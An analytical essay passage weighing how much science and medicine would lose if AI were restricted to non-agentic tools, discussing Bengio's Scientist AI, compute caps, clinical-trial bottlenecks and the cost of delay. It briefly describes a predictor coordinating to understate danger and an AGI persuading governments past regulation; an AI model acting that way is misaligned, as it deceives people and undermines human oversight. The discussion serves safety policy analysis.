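Bengio and colleagues think narrow networks might be enough for now, or could at least assist researchers, because most investigations concern one area of science. For problems that need a more creative, general model, they suggest using a large non-agentic model to train narrow ones, which would inherit some of its ability to generalise but contain only the relevant scientific knowledge. This approach might be legal under the third regime but illegal under the second, because Aguirre's cap would also count the large model's compute.

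A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), argues mathematically that the predictor would be safe. It proposes training data that separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the predictor for what happens after people receive its answers. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many answers. Nothing in the training pushes it to do so, so under the paper's assumptions a predictor that does this is very unlikely to emerge. If creative thought requires some agency, developers would put that agency in separate code that people can inspect.

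The proof doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or larger agents that use the predictor as a part. It also states what the data preparation must achieve, but not how to achieve it. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio is scientific director, says it expects the system to generate hypotheses in fields from medicine to climate change. But in April 2026, Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that LawZero still needed more engineers and computing power to build it. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a version to match the leading models would cost billions.

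### Whether research needs an AI that acts

*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a system like this can't do science properly. Its theoretical objection is that observations alone don't reveal causes. If patients who take a drug live longer, the drug may work, or doctors may be giving it to healthier patients. Both explanations fit the records equally well. To tell which is right, somebody has to give the drug to patients chosen at random, or make an assumption about how doctors choose whom to treat.

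That is correct, but a person can run the experiments. Scientist AI could propose the trial and doctors could run it. The scientific literature also already contains the results of many experiments.

The practical objection is stronger. The post argues that the best way to do science is to actively look for information, so a laboratory that stops its AI from exploring will fall behind its rivals. The delay depends on how long each test takes. Suppose a project needs 1,000 tests in a row and a person takes ten minutes to approve each one. If a test takes one minute, the approvals lengthen the project from 17 hours to 183. If a test takes a week, they add one week to a project of 1,000 weeks. Barring AI from acting on its own would therefore do the most damage in mathematics and computing, and much less in medicine.

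Automated laboratories could change this by making biological tests faster. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes AI systems that generate hypotheses, run the experiments in an autonomous laboratory, process the results and start again. Some of this could continue under the third regime if a narrow system ran the robots and a general model only suggested what to test. Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents, such as one operating a drug discovery robot, might be safe enough if their abilities were limited.

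A ban on acting could also make models less capable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that systems confined to calculation will be less intelligent and less valuable than ones that learn by acting. A law could reduce this loss if it let developers train models through trial and error and applied the ban only after training. Scientist AI's design is stricter because it rules out training that rewards a model for its effects on the world.

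Bengio now plans to go beyond the third regime. He told Wiblin that an honest predictor can become an agent if developers ask it how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely. The 2025 paper listed turning the predictor into an agent as a danger. Bengio believes the same kind of mathematics can make such an agent safe, but the published proof doesn't cover that kind of agent.

### How much faster science would go

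A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea of the difference between tools and general models:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

If narrow tools make 30 percent of research work ten times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole goes 1.37 times as fast. If general models do the same for 50 percent of the work, research as a whole goes 1.82 times as fast. The 30 and 50 percent shares are illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

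Making the AI itself faster would add little. In a hypothetical ten-year project, tools can accelerate three years of work, general models can accelerate those three and two more, and no AI can shorten the other five. Even if the accelerated work took no time, the project would be only 1.43 times as fast with tools and twice as fast with general models. The length of the work that no AI can shorten matters much more, and the table shows how the speed-ups change as those five years become longer or shorter.

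| Years no AI can shorten | Total without AI | With tools | With general models | Speed-up from tools | Speed-up from general models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 12 years | 9.3 years | 7.5 years | 1.29 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 10 years | 7.3 years | 5.5 years | 1.37 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 8 years | 5.3 years | 3.5 years | 1.51 | 2.29 |
| 1 | 6 years | 3.3 years | 1.5 years | 1.82 | 4.00 |

In every row, a project takes 1.8 years longer with tools than with general models. But a laboratory that does one project after another would complete 24 percent more projects with general models in the first row, and 120 percent more in the last. Restricting AI to tools would therefore reduce scientific output relatively little while other things delay projects, but a lot once those delays are gone.

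The formula leaves out projects that tools could never finish. If a discovery depends on a connection that neither the tools nor the scientists would make, the delay could be much longer than 1.8 years.

### What holds medicine up

In *AI vs Cancer*, Emilia Javorsky disputes the promise that superintelligent AI would cure cancer. She is a physician-scientist who, like Aguirre, works at the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, she argues that the complexity of biology, poor data and badly designed incentives hold back a cure more than a lack of intelligence does. She still sees realistic uses for AI in drug development, clinical trials and reducing paperwork.

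Her examples include drugs that science could deliver but companies had no reason to sell. Doctors have to use new antibiotics sparingly so that bacteria don't become resistant, which limits sales. The cancer drug tanespimycin was hard to produce and its patent was about to expire, so further investment made little financial sense. A better model of the cell wouldn't have changed either calculation.

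Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck*, argues that the main bottlenecks are clinical trials and regulation. Trials take about seven years and cost more than a billion dollars per drug. They also produce the human data that better AI models would need, so slow trials delay the models too. She gives the example of KJ, a baby whose life doctors saved with a gene-editing treatment made only for him. Scientists know how to make such treatments, but high manufacturing costs, due partly to regulatory requirements, make it hard to do the same for the next child.

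Teslo also points to Eroom's law, the observation that the number of new drugs approved per dollar of research fell for decades while scientific tools improved enormously. This is good evidence that better science alone doesn't guarantee more medicines. However, she notes that the decline seems to have eased in the past decade, partly because genetics has helped companies predict which drugs will work, so knowledge can make a difference. (Companies also moved towards cancer and rare diseases, where approval is often easier.)

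Teslo's other evidence comes from China, whose companies now account for more than half of the licensing deals that big Western drug firms make, up from none a decade ago. She treats this as a natural experiment in the value of faster trials, although Chinese biotechnology has surely changed in other ways too.

If these arguments are right, science would lose little by restricting AI to tools, at least for now. But Teslo wants governments to speed up trials, and if they do, medicine will move down the table, towards the rows where general models make the greatest difference.

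### Replies from Marcus and Amodei

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much of Javorsky's essay but thinks she underrates how much medicine needs better algorithms and how far away they are. He quotes David Ricks, head of the drug company Eli Lilly, who says language models do poorly on biology and chemistry questions because they are trained on human language. Marcus thinks beating cancer will take economic reform and deeper forms of AI that can reason about biology. In the near term, he expects the most from better tools for people, such as tools for recruiting patients for trials.

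He also cites an analysis in which 92 percent of drugs that worked in animals were toxic in humans. If that is right, companies have to test 12 or 13 such drugs in people for each one that passes. An AI that raised the pass rate from 8 to 16 percent would halve the number of trials per success without shortening any of them. So intelligence could ease the bottleneck Teslo describes, although a narrow system for predicting toxicity might be enough.

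In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei accepts that experiments and trials will slow AI down. But he argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and that regulators can approve very effective ones much faster. The statistics partly support this argument. A trial that compares two groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A trial of a weak drug (d = 0.2) needs about 400 patients per group, while a trial of a strong one (d = 0.8) needs about 25. But doctors would still have to follow many patients for years to find rare or delayed side effects.

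Amodei's forecast for biology amounts to a tenfold speed-up. According to the formula, however fast AI is, this is possible only if it can accelerate at least 90 percent of the work. AI would have to shorten trials, make most of them unnecessary, or run far more research in parallel. Marcus calls Amodei's claims about doubling human lifespan within a decade "deluded".

Someone from an AI company gave Teslo another answer over dinner. He expected AGI to be so persuasive that political obstacles such as regulation would stop mattering. That benefit would require a system that could persuade governments, which is the kind of power that supporters of restrictions most want to prevent.

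### If AI did all the scientific work

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what would happen to growth if AGI could do every kind of work. He calls a task a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless people or machines do more of it, or its value rises without limit. In his model, technology improves through scientific work but ideas get harder to find, and a number β measures how quickly. Once AGI does all the bottleneck work in science, technology grows in the long run at the rate

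g_Z = g_Q ÷ β

where g_Q is the growth rate of computing power. Without AGI, growth in the number of people takes the place of g_Q. Suppose β is 2, computing power grows by 10 percent a year and the population by 1 percent. Technology then grows by 5 percent a year with AGI and 0.5 percent without it, so it doubles in about 14 years instead of about 140.

Even then, growth doesn't explode, because it depends on building more computers. The result also assumes that computers can do everything science needs, including physical work, if they have enough compute and energy. A five-year follow-up of patients takes five years with any amount of compute, so the model leaves out much of what worries Teslo. (Restrepo discloses that he sits on an advisory council for Anthropic.)

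In this model, the effect of a tools-only rule depends on whether any essential task stays with people. A cap on each AI model's training wouldn't limit the world's total computing power. But if the law reserved some step for scientists, such as choosing the questions, and nothing could substitute for it, progress would again depend on the number of scientists. Science would lose little in the restriction's first few years and more with each decade.

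### A cap fixed in FLOP

A compute cap would probably become less restrictive over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose it takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model to a useful depth in one science, and each additional science takes the same amount. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP then allows ten sciences in one model. If better methods halve the compute needed every year, the same cap allows 20 sciences after one year and 80 after three. Sciences share a lot of mathematics and method, so the tenth would probably take less compute than the first. A developer could also choose greater depth instead of more fields.

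A cap on training also doesn't limit how long a model works on a problem. Even under Aguirre's separate speed limit, a model could do in one day what would take 27 years at a human pace.

So a rule that excluded a broad scientific model today might permit one a few years later, and science would lose less. The rule would also become less safe, because the same improvements would allow more dangerous models. Each time regulators lowered the cap in response, science would lose some of what it had gained.

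### The price of waiting

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre is willing to let cures come later, because waiting only postpones the benefits of AGI, while a catastrophe would be permanent. He expects almost everyone would still receive those benefits, and adds that new treatments would be of little use if AI led to global conflict or the collapse of society.

The reply is that "almost everyone" leaves out the people who die in the meantime. *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast critical of the AI companies, says that in practice the argument becomes that if superintelligent AI can cure cancer, anyone who wants to slow it down is standing in the way of the cure (Your Undivided Attention's *AI and Cancer*).

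Both sides are comparing deaths from delay with deaths from a possible catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, waiting saves as many lives as it costs when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by

(preventable deaths per year × years of delay) ÷ 8 billion

| Deaths that faster AI would prevent | Delay | Lives lost by waiting | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
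|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million a year | 1.8 years | 1.8 million | 0.02 percentage points |
| All cancer deaths, about 10 million a year | 10 years | 100 million | 1.25 percentage points |
| All deaths, about 60 million a year | 10 years | 600 million | 7.5 percentage points |

Bengio told Wiblin that even a 1 percent chance of something going really wrong was unacceptable to him. By the table's count, removing a 1 percent chance of extinction would easily justify the delay in the first row but not in the other two. Those rows assume that unrestricted AI would end all cancer deaths, or all deaths, ten years sooner than tools would, which is very unlikely if Javorsky and Teslo are right about what holds medicine up. The table also leaves out future generations, and including them would enormously strengthen the case for waiting.

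Aguirre's argument depends on waiting to reduce the risk, though. Waiting will achieve little if other countries keep building AGI, or if nobody uses the time to learn how to make it safe. The argument also depends on the delay ending. If governments never agreed on how safe AGI had to be before they would allow it, a ten-year pause could last fifty years. Even at a million preventable deaths a year, those extra 40 years would mean another 40 million deaths.
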